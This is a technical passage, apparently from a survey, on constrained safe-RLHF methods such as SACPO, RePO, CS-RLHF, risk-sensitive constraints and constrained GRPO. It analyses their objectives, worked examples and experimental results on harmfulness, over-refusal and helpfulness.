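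Over five seeds, both versions scored higher in evaluation than PPO with fixed weights, even though PPO's weights were the best of ten initial runs. The version with equality constraints was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering its thresholds by 10 percent worsened the results, so the method depends on finding the proxy points accurately. This requires some access to the true evaluation, which a reward model is supposed to replace. A variant that adjusts the thresholds during a single run reduces the computation but still needs that access. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the approach to a reward model that was itself a language model.

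### SACPO: alignment in two stages

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid PPO and train for helpfulness and safety one after the other. Their method, SACPO, starts from the formula for the best policy at a given multiplier,

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( (R − νC)/β ).

This is FOCOPS's target policy with the reference model in place of the current policy. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so one can multiply the reference probabilities by exp(R/β) to get a helpful model and then multiply that model's probabilities by exp(−νC/β), though the order should not matter. The second step is itself an alignment problem, with the helpful model as the reference and β/ν as the KL weight.

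In the two-action example with β = 0.5 and ν = 2.55, the reward step raises p from 0.5 to 0.98, and the safety step then lowers it to 0.25. In the opposite order, p first falls to 0.006 and then rises to 0.25. The final policy is the same, but the intermediate policies are extreme. A network trained on limited data may not reproduce them accurately enough for the second step to reach that final policy.

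Each step can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on recorded pairs of responses without training a reward model or generating new responses. DPO uses the formula above, solved for the reward, to express the reward in terms of the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference's. A related method, KTO, needs only a label of good or bad for each response. The two steps can use different methods and prompts.

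SACPO has the user try several values of β/ν rather than learning ν during training, because Wachi and colleagues consider evaluations of a language model too noisy to adjust ν. A variant that needs less computation, P-SACPO, trains one model for helpfulness, retrains it with a deliberately high ν, and averages the weights of the two models in different proportions. No theorem guarantees that such an average meets the limit, but it worked well in the experiments, where both models came from the same original model.

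The theory assumes that some policy meets the limit by a margin and that the true reward and safety scores are linear functions of known features. If the estimated safety score meets the limit, the true violation has a bound that grows exponentially with the uncertainty of the estimates divided by β. At β = 0.1, a combined uncertainty of 0.5 multiplies the bound by about 22,000. DPO removes the separate cost model, but errors about harm remain in the policy, which it learns from the same kind of labels.

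The SACPO experiments started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Safe RLHF and used more than 30,000 of Safe RLHF's comparisons. Models trained with DPO or KTO for helpfulness and then DPO for safety scored higher than Safe RLHF's on both criteria in GPT-4 evaluations, even though Safe RLHF's later rounds had more and better data. Using KTO for the safety step gave much worse results. Training for safety first usually produced comparable models, except at the strongest setting of the second step.

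Wachi and colleagues tested helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 red-teaming prompts. They used separate prompts because, in early trials with red-teaming prompts for both, GPT-4 rated safe models as more helpful than people did. The original Safe RLHF evaluation used the same red-teaming prompts for both, so its GPT-4 helpfulness scores may be too high.

### Does the final model converge?

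During fine-tuning, a harmful response goes to the cost model rather than a user, so temporary violations matter less than they do on a physical robot. Violations matter more in the model that developers release, which is usually the last one, but standard primal-dual guarantees often apply only to the average of all the policies from training.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, address this with an optimistic method, which predicts the next policy and multiplier at each round and uses these predictions in the actual updates. They prove that the last policy and multiplier approach the optimum at a geometric rate, meaning the bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor at every update. The result covers exact updates over all possible policies. It assumes that rewards are bounded, that some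 policy stays strictly within every limit, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability.

For a neural network, the theorem guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood of the optimum, and it requires natural gradient steps and smooth log-probabilities. The size of the neighbourhood depends on errors in the updates and on the minimum probability of a response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that minimum is at most about 10^−450 for 100-token responses, so the theorem is of little use for predicting accuracy in practice.

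Li and colleagues illustrate the need for optimism with a two-action problem in which the plain method oscillates and theirs converges. They use a KL weight of 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier. A calculation near the solution shows that the plain method can also converge. If it updates the policy and multiplier simultaneously, it converges when the multiplier's step size is below about 0.24. If it uses the new policy to update the multiplier, it converges even at 0.6. The KL term adds damping that the original two-action example lacks, so oscillation in RLHF depends heavily on the step sizes.

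The experiment on a real language model used the same 7-billion-parameter starting point and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. Li and colleagues replaced natural gradients with PPO's clipped updates and applied the prediction only to the multiplier. Where the plain method uses the current gradient g_t to change log ν, theirs uses

2g_t − g_{t−1} = g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1}).

The added difference is the proportional term of PID control, which PPO-EAL-m also adds to its multiplier. The optimistic version met the safety limit and earned more reward, while the plain version became less safe. However, the researchers deliberately chose step sizes that would destabilize the plain method. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the policy's was about five times that in Safe RLHF. The results show that the correction helps in an unstable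 setting, but not how much it helps at ordinary step sizes. The final evaluation also used learned reward and cost models, so it could not detect errors in how those models score harm.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the multiplier as part of an uncertain objective and train the policy against the worst case. They prove convergence to a point where the gradient is nearly zero, at a rate of 1/√K after K rounds, and report a language-model safety experiment whose results agree with the theory. The theorem requires the objective to be strongly concave in the uncertain part, but a standard Lagrangian is linear in its multiplier, so the guarantee would apply to the constrained problem only if a term were added.

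Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze conversations of unlimited length and remove the learned reward and cost models. Their first algorithm asks M people to compare outcomes in every round and converts the share who prefer each one into an advantage. After T rounds, the average reward gap and the average violation are both of order

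1/√T + √(log M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ),

where H is the length of the conversations that people judge. The three terms come from optimization, disagreement among a limited number of judges, and cutting the conversations short. The proof assumes a separate parameter for every state and action, a strictly feasible policy and a known formula for how differences in quality affect people's choices.

The first algorithm also needs comparisons for every state and action in every round, which is impossible for a language model. A second algorithm needs fewer comparisons per round because it compares the current policy with a slightly altered one, but its optimization error shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4). Liu, Kline and Wei tested both in a simulation with 10 states and 4 actions, without a language model. The simulated judges followed the assumed formula exactly, so the test included random disagreement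 but no systematic mistakes about what is harmful.

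## RePO and CS-RLHF: penalizing only the unsafe side of the cost

Safe RLHF limits the average score from its cost model, which gives harmless answers negative scores. Suppose a language model answers two prompts, one at a cost of +2 and the other at a cost of −3. The average is −0.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the first answer is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation and proposes RePO, which applies the hinge max(0, C) to each answer's cost C before averaging. The hinge is 2 for the first answer and 0 for the second, so making the second answer safer cannot offset the first.

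Compensation also affects what the model learns. Lowering the second cost from −3 to −4 reduces the average as much as lowering the first from 2 to 1, so training lowers costs wherever doing so reduces reward the least. Making a refusal more cautious may reduce reward very little, whereas giving up a harmful answer that scores highly for helpfulness reduces it a lot. Once the average is below the limit, the multiplier falls and the pressure to reduce harm weakens. The model can end up too restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others.

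To test this, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the limit on average, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did not make the model safer, but further training with RePO did. They repeated the experiment with five seeds on prompts where the starting model was at or above the limit. Near the end of training, about a third of the answers from the Safe RLHF model were still unsafe, compared with a few in each batch of 128 from the RePO model.

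### RePO's objective

RePO's goal is that C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer the model can give to every training prompt. This is one constraint per answer, but a single equation covers them all:

E[ max(0, C(x, y)) ] = 0.

The hinge is never negative, so its average is zero only if unsafe answers have zero probability. Adding the hinge to the usual objective with a penalty factor κ gives

maximize E[ R − κ · max(0, C) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

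Peng and colleagues prove that choosing the policy against the worst possible κ is equivalent to the constrained problem, because a policy with any chance of an unsafe answer can receive an arbitrarily large penalty. For a fixed κ, the gradient is

E[ ∇log π(y|x) · ( R − κ · max(0, C) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ) ].

An answer with cost −3 therefore counts only for its reward, while one with cost 2 loses 2κ.

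A language model cannot meet the constraint exactly, because its output layer gives every token some probability and so never rules out a harmful text. In the two-action example with the KL term used for Safe RLHF (β = 0.5), where any cost above zero now counts as a violation, the optimal policy chooses "fast" with a probability of about 1 in 400 at κ = 5 and 5 in a trillion at κ = 15. The hinge in P3O can be exact at a finite factor, but this one cannot, because the KL term keeps the optimal probability of "fast" above zero. The per-answer rule also changes the problem, because RePO aims to eliminate "fast" altogether, while a limit of 0.25 on average cost allows the agent to go fast a quarter of the time.

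RePO raises the penalty factor during training by

κ ← min( κ_max, κ + α · (batch average of max(0, C)) ).

The factor κ never falls, because the hinge is never negative. Peng and colleagues emphasize that κ is not a Lagrange multiplier and that the usual duality conditions fail, since no policy can have an average hinge below zero. But the update is PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier rule with the hinge as the cost, a limit of zero and a cap.

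### How RePO updates the model

PPO works with advantages, and a negative cost advantage does not mean that an answer is safe. If a prompt's answers cost 5 on average, one with a cost of 2 has an advantage of −3 but is still harmful. RePO therefore divides each batch according to the sign of C. For safe answers it maximizes the clipped reward surrogate alone. For unsafe answers it maximizes

(1/(1 + κ)) · [ clipped reward surrogate − κ · clipped cost surrogate ].

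CRPO, by contrast, takes either a reward step or a cost step in each iteration, depending on the average cost. With costs of +2 and −3, the average is −0.5, so CRPO would take a reward step on both prompts. With costs of +4 and −3, the average is 0.5, so it would take a cost step on both, making the safe answer more cautious as well. In either case, RePO raises reward on the safe answer and mainly lowers cost on the unsafe one in the same update.

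Splitting the batch does not quite reproduce the gradient of the rectified objective, because RePO computes cost advantages from the original costs, including negative ones. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers with costs of 8, 1 and −3. Their average is 2, so the cost advantages are 6, −1 and −5. RePO uses only the first two, so its cost term raises the probability of the mildly harmful answer but gives the safe one no direct increase. Applying the hinge first would give costs of 8, 1 and 0 and advantages of 5, −2 and −3, so the safe answer would gain the most.

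Dividing by 1 + κ also weakens the effect of raising κ. The cost term's weight is κ/(1 + κ), which rises only from 0.5 to 0.94 as κ increases from its initial 1 to the cap of 15 used for Alpaca-7B. Peng and colleagues also multiply the reward surrogate by 0.1 and leave the cost surrogate at full size. The balance between lowering cost on unsafe answers and raising reward on safe ones depends more on this fixed scale than on κ.

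### What RePO achieved

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2 3B on prompts from Safe RLHF's dataset, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. The table shows the change in reward relative to the starting model and two safety rates, one measured with the cost model on the dataset's test prompts and the other with GPT-4o on 100 of those prompts plus 418 from other safety datasets.

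| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
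| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B shows compensation. Its average cost was 12.5 below the limit, yet more than 9 percent of its answers were unsafe. RePO's average cost was only slightly lower, but it gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers.

The first safety rate comes from the same cost model that guided the training, so GPT-4o's lower figures are a more independent test. GPT-4o judged 94 percent of the RePO-trained Alpaca's answers safe on Safe RLHF's own test prompts, but only 49 percent on prompts involving physical dangers. A per-answer penalty has no effect on harms that the cost model doesn't recognize.

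The RePO and Safe RLHF runs differed in more than the hinge, though Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the hinge alone. On Llama, for example, RePO's policy learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's.

The effect on helpfulness is less certain. The reward changes come from a dataset built to study harmful requests, and Peng and colleagues did not test how often the model refuses harmless ones. They also had GPT-4o compare answers from the RePO and Safe RLHF versions of Llama on Safe RLHF's test prompts, and told it to prioritize harmlessness. GPT-4o rated 86 percent of RePO's answers safe and 73 percent of Safe RLHF's, but it preferred the two models equally often, which suggests that RePO's answers were worse in other respects.

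### CS-RLHF: a hinge on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply the hinge after averaging:

maximize E[R] − κ · max(0, E[C] − d) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

CS-RLHF applies P3O's penalty to a language model, with κ fixed at 20. A safe answer can still offset an unsafe one. At a limit of 0, for example, two answers with costs of +2 and −3 incur no penalty because their average cost is below the limit. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average, and argue that a per-answer constraint would be brittle because it would mean optimizing against the worst possible response. RePO avoids that problem because it weights each violation by how often it occurs.

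CS-RLHF's cost is a probability of harm between 0 and 1, which limits how much a safe answer can offset a harmful one. But a limit of d = 0.4 would still allow a model to give answers rated certainly harmful 40 percent of the time if the rest were rated perfectly safe. The published settings list d as −0.4 and −0.5, which no average between 0 and 1 can meet, but these values probably follow Safe RLHF's opposite sign convention. If the code used them literally, the hinge was always active and the method was a fixed penalty on cost.

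In practice, the program averages the cost over a minibatch and adds the cost term only if that average exceeds d. With one answer per minibatch, the rule would apply to each answer separately. The settings list four prompts per device, so if the program averages over those four, safe answers can offset only unsafe ones in the same group. P3O's penalty disappears once the update has reduced the predicted cost enough, whereas CS-RLHF's cost term remains for the whole update.

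### The bound on violations

Suppose rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Pandit and colleagues state that if κ ≥ R_max/ε, the best policy for the penalized objective earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy and exceeds the limit by at most ε. They prove the bound on the excess by contradiction. If the excess were larger than ε, the penalty would be more than R_max, making the objective negative. A feasible policy has no penalty, so its objective equals its reward, and it would be the better choice.

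The last step assumes that the feasible policy's reward is not negative, but reward models also give negative scores. Suppose a safe answer has reward −1, and an unsafe one has reward 1 and an excess of 1.5ε. Then R_max = 1 and κ = 1/ε, so the unsafe answer scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the safe answer's −1. Doubling the requirement to κ ≥ 2R_max/ε fixes the proof.

The result needs no convexity or duality conditions, unlike the exactness proof for P3O, but it requires a much larger factor. Training clips scores at 50, so if rewards reach that value, κ = 20 guarantees only that the cost exceeds its limit by at most 2.5, or 5 with the correction. The guarantee is uninformative at these settings because a cost between 0 and 1 cannot exceed a limit of 0.4 by more than 0.6.

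A Lagrangian approach can guarantee the same bound on violation as the hinge, although Pandit and colleagues claim otherwise. Suppose a policy maximizes J_R − ν(J_C − d) with ν fixed at 2R_max/ε. If it exceeded the limit by more than ε, its objective would be below −R_max. Every feasible policy has an objective of at least −R_max, because the cost term cannot lower it. The violation is therefore at most ε.

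The hinge's real advantage is higher reward. In the two-action example, the corrected bound with ε = 0.1 requires a factor of 60. At that factor, the hinge yields a reward of 1.5, while a fixed multiplier yields 1. Pandit and colleagues also object that Lagrangian guarantees cover only an average of policies, but the optimistic method of Li and colleagues is an exception.

### A cost model trained on meaning

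CS-RLHF also replaces Safe RLHF's cost model, which Pandit and colleagues found reacted to alarming words even in refusals and harmless explanations. To build the new one, they fine-tuned the last six layers of Llama 2 7B Chat on 2,500 prompts and responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe according to their meaning, including harmless responses with sensitive words.

They also argue that Safe RLHF's ranking loss is flawed because comparisons between responses outnumber safety labels. In their example, both responses are safe and one has a cost of −0.9. With twice as many comparisons as labels, the loss is minimized when the other response's cost is about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side. However, Safe RLHF's published loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so each response has as many labels as comparisons. The loss is then minimized when the second response's cost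 is −0.45, which is still safe.

In a test on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's data, the new approach classified 970 responses correctly. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 578 correctly, mostly because it flagged harmless responses as unsafe. That 57.8 percent accuracy is far below the 84 to 96 percent reported for Safe RLHF's own cost models, so the test may have used a different threshold or input format.

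A stronger test compared four models, one for each combination of cost model and training objective. Both people and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, judged the models' answers to the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
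| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Each change helped on its own, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. This is good evidence for the cost model but weaker evidence for the hinge, because the experiment did not include a fixed linear penalty of the same strength. The third combination may also have been at a disadvantage. The excess cost is at most 1 on the new scale but could be 6 or more on the old one, so the same step size would raise the multiplier much more slowly.

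### Tuning, refusals and helpfulness

Both methods still need tuning. RePO needs a starting factor, a cap, a learning rate and the relative scale of reward and cost, and Peng and colleagues changed the last three when they moved from Alpaca to Llama. CS-RLHF needs a limit and a single factor, κ, but its results depend a good deal on κ. When Pandit and colleagues let κ vary between 3 and 10, about half the answers to jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's safeguards) remained unsafe. At κ = 30, the cost model rated every answer safe, but many had low rewards, including answers that had been acceptable before.

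CS-RLHF has the better evidence on refusals. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful ones. According to human judges, CS-RLHF responded appropriately to 225 of the harmless prompts and refused 191 of the harmful ones, compared with 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF. The extra safety did not lead to more needless refusals on this test.

In direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, counting ties as half a win, CS-RLHF had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 54 percent for helpfulness and 59 percent for harmlessness. Against SACPO, the rates were 60 and 52 percent. Pandit and colleagues summarize these results as a preference of about 60 percent on both criteria, but CS-RLHF did not reach that level on both against any one method. Many of the prompts came from the same collection as the cost model's training data.

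Pandit and colleagues do use a per-answer hinge when generating responses. The program draws several candidates and selects the one with the highest R − κ · max(0, C − d), so a safe candidate cannot offset an unsafe one. In a test with 80 prompts and ten candidates per prompt, a human reviewer judged 73 of CS-RLHF's selected answers both safe and helpful, compared with 44 for Safe RLHF. Drawing ten candidates means generating ten times as much text per prompt. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also trades reward against cost during generation, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

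### Constraints on each example and on the tail

RePO uses one penalty factor for all prompts, although some are much harder to make safe than others. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier, which rises while the model violates that example's constraint. The method is supervised fine-tuning with an augmented Lagrangian. Its safety constraints require the probability of a refusal to be above one threshold on every harmful prompt and below another on every harmless one, which directly limits needless refusals.

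The experiments also test the alternative of keeping the average constraint but setting a stricter limit. In a search-ranking task, stricter average limits left the largest violations almost unchanged. In the safety task, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average over the worst 5 percent of examples, was 0.31 with an average constraint and 0.09 with individual ones. The model with individual constraints refused every harmful test prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5 percent. With an average constraint, reaching the same refusal rate reduced the win rate by 9 percent.

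Some constraints are impossible to meet, for instance when an example has the wrong label. Hounie and colleagues therefore let the program loosen individual limits, subject to a penalty that grows with the square of the loosening. With a smaller penalty, the model stayed more helpful but refused fewer harmful prompts.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model and a reference model, compares them rank by rank, and requires the overall improvement to reach a threshold. In its basic form, RAD counts only the ranks that improved. If the reference model's costs are −3 and +2 and the new model's are −23 and +5, the improvements are 20 and 0, which average 10 and meet the paper's threshold of 10. The constraint ignores the fact that the harmful answer became worse, so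 it lets improvements in safe answers offset harmful ones even more than an ordinary average does. The paper's guarantee of lower risk therefore requires that no rank's cost gets worse.

Putting all the weight on the highest costs, as CVaR does, reduces the problem. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the training cost model rated 97 percent of answers safe with CVaR weights, compared with 92 percent with equal weights on all ranks and 93 percent for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's 29 percent of the time and more harmful 25 percent of the time, a difference within the variation between seeds.

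Other methods address different kinds of risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to low rewards and has no separate cost limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* trains under a pessimistic cost limit, then tests the finished model using a statistical upper bound on its average cost. This guards against an unlucky sample, but because the bound is on the average, very safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

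## Constrained GRPO: multipliers under group normalization

Safe RLHF trains value networks alongside the language model because PPO needs them to estimate advantages. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value network because it compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO also rescales the scores within each group of answers. This complicates adding a learned multiplier ν, because the rescaling undoes much of the multiplier's effect if ν times the cost is subtracted first.

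### Advantages from a group of answers

The value network in PPO is typically about as large as the language model itself. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the last token of an answer. GRPO instead samples G answers to each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where std is the standard deviation within the group. Every token of the answer gets this same advantage. The program then maximizes a clipped objective like PPO's,

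(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min( r_it · A_i, clip(r_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i and r_it is the probability ratio of its token t. If four answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. In the original experiments, with 64 answers per question, GRPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

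Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. If half of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only one is correct, it is 0.24, so the division magnifies the differences about twice as much. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that two popular variants treat this standard deviation differently from GRPO: Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero.

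### How standardizing weakens the multiplier

The obvious way to add a cost is to compute S = R − νC for each answer and standardize S within the group. Let Z_R and Z_C be the reward and the cost after standardizing each on its own. The advantage is then

A = (σ_R/σ_S) · Z_R − (ν · σ_C/σ_S) · Z_C,

where σ_R, σ_C and σ_S are the group's standard deviations of R, C and S. The weight on cost is therefore νσ_C/σ_S instead of ν, and σ_S itself grows with ν.

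Suppose four answers have rewards (1, 1, 0, 0) and costs (1, 0, 1, 0). The rewards and costs each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are uncorrelated, so σ_S is 0.5 · √(1 + ν²). At ν = 1, the weights on standardized reward and cost are both 0.71. Raising ν to 4 increases the weight on cost only to 0.97 and reduces the weight on reward to 0.24. Without division by σ_S, the same change would have quadrupled the weight on cost and left the weight on reward unchanged.

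The ratio of the two weights is still 4, so this group moves the policy in the direction given by the Lagrangian. The distortion appears when the update combines groups. If the answers to one prompt differ only in reward and the answers to another differ only in cost, the advantages in both groups are 1 and −1, whether ν is 0.01 or 100. The multiplier therefore has no effect on the balance between the two prompts, which it is supposed to set.

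The multiplier also loses its gradual effect when reward and cost rise together. In the two-action example, the reward is 1 + 2C, so S = 1 + (2 − ν)C. After standardization, "fast" has one advantage for all ν below 2 and the negative of that value for all ν above 2, so the multiplier acts as a switch, much like CRPO's cost test. If the reward is the negative of the cost, then S = −(1 + ν)C, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + ν.

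### Standardizing each signal first

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the formula for the distorted weights and propose reversing the order. Constrained GRPO standardizes the reward and each cost separately, then combines them:

A = w_R · Z_R − Σ_k ν_k · Z_Ck.

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so raising one multiplier still lowers the other weights, but by a known amount. With weights of 0.2 on reward and 0.8 on cost, a group whose samples differ only in reward now has advantages of ±0.2, and one whose samples differ only in cost has advantages of ±0.8.

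Each cost is 1 if an answer or trajectory breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the limit d is a maximum violation rate. The multipliers follow the usual update rule.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed a similar remedy for several rewards with fixed weights and no constraints, which is to standardize each reward before adding them. In their example, each of two answers to a prompt can earn up to two points, one from each reward. Standardizing the total gives the same advantages whether the better answer leads by one point or two, while standardizing each reward first makes its advantage twice as large when it leads by two. They also tried omitting the division by the standard deviation, but the model then failed to learn the required format on a tool-calling task.

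Standardizing first does not preserve the original Lagrangian, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. In units of the original reward, the weight on a unit of cost becomes (ν/w_R) · σ_R/σ_C, which varies from prompt to prompt. In the two-action example, Z_R equals Z_C, so the two signals balance when ν/w_R is 1 instead of 2. P3O's rescaled advantages lower this threshold in the same way. This does no harm with a single prompt, since the multiplier can still settle where p = 0.25.

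With several prompts, standardizing reward and cost separately can reduce reward. Suppose that "fast" brings a reward of 11 instead of 3 on half of the prompts, and the limit of 0.25 applies to the average cost over all prompts. The best policy goes fast half the time on the high-reward prompts and never on the others, for an average reward of 3.5. But separate standardization gives both kinds of prompt identical advantages, so a policy that starts with the same p on both ends at 0.25 on both, for an average reward of only 2.5. Combining reward and cost before standardizing would have moved the two probabilities in opposite directions at any ν between 2 and 10, as the Lagrangian requires. Separate standardization lets the multiplier control how much cost matters overall, but discards information about which prompts offer the most reward for accepting cost.

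### Gridworld, driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues first tested an agent that had to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid. A fifth of the tiles were lava, and the agent's battery drained as it moved. The limits were 1 percent each for stepping on lava and for running low on charge. Over five seeds, the combine-first version drove both rates almost to zero early in training and kept them there, although its multipliers were small. The standardize-first version let the rates rise toward their limits and learned more consistently. In a separate test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 made the combine-first agent avoid lava almost completely. This fits the calculation above, in which a tiny multiplier has the full effect on groups that differ only in cost.

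The driving experiment had the opposite problem. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned four seconds of driving from camera images. The reward combined progress, comfort and similar measures. At-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction each had a limit of 1 percent. In the combine-first version, the multiplier for leaving the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the policy never met that limit and kept increasing its progress along the route. A likely reason is that in scenes where all the sampled plans obeyed the rules, only the reward varied, and standardizing restored it to full size however small its weight.

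The table shows compliance with two of the rules and progress on 450 real test scenes. It then gives the benchmark's overall score on those scenes and on a harder synthetic set. The overall score ranges from 0 to 1, and a serious violation normally makes it 0 for that scene.

| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Score, real | Score, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
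| Supervised starting model | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, overall score as reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO, combine first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardize first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Standardizing first improved the overall score on both sets and in two further comparisons with fixed weights. The advantage over PPO-Lagrangian is less clear, because PPO-Lagrangian caused fewer collisions and scored higher on the synthetic scenes. However, PPO-Lagrangian required a second 3-billion-parameter model as its value network. No method met all the limits on the test scenes. The standardize-first policy left the drivable area in 7.2 percent of the real scenes, against a limit of 1 percent.

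The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required answers to be correct, properly formatted and whole numbers. The required accuracy was 75 percent for the smallest model, 90 percent for the middle one and 95 percent for the largest. The table gives accuracy on test problems and, in brackets, the average answer length in tokens.

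| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |
| GDPO | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| Constrained GRPO, combine first | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, standardize first | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of Constrained GRPO, since both had the same targets. Standardizing first gave accuracy 5 to 16 percentage points higher than combining first. GDPO had no accuracy target, so its shorter and less accurate answers partly reflect a different goal. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met all the thresholds on the training problems and attribute the lower test figures to a small shift in performance. That explanation is plausible for the standardize-first models, which fell 4 to 10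 points short of their targets on the test, but less so for the largest combine-first model, which fell 22 points short.

The limits are still hard to choose. If one is impossible to meet, its multiplier keeps growing, and because the weights sum to 1, progress on everything else can stop.

### A budget on harmful answers

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) studied a case in which the reward and the cost are nearly the same signal. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters received requests whose harmful intent might be in the text, the image or only the combination. A second model, the scorer, estimated the probability p that an answer gave real help with a harmful request. For harmful requests, the reward was 1 − p and the cost was p, with the average cost limited to 10 percent. For benign requests, the reward favoured useful answers, and a separate limit of 10 percent applied to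 refusals.

The score of an answer to a harmful request, including the multiplier, is 1 − (1 + ν)p, so standardizing it within the group cancels the factor 1 + ν. In three runs with this setup, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, while the scorer's estimate of harm on the training prompts stayed at 15 to 21 percent, above the limit. On separate test prompts, 10.2 percent of answers were harmful, compared with 8.9 percent for ordinary GRPO with no limits. Because the multiplier had no effect on these groups, the violation persisted and the multiplier kept rising.

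Han found another failure in the scorer. GRPO needs the scorer to rank the answers within a group correctly, but the multiplier's update compares the scorer's average with the limit d, so the average has to be right as well. Suppose the scorer's average exceeds the true rate by b. If the multiplier settles strictly between zero and its cap, the scorer's average equals d, so the true rate is d − b. If b is so large that d − b is below any rate the policy can reach, the multiplier rises to its cap. If b is negative enough, the multiplier falls to zero, as in the Safe RLHF example of a cost model that underestimates harm.

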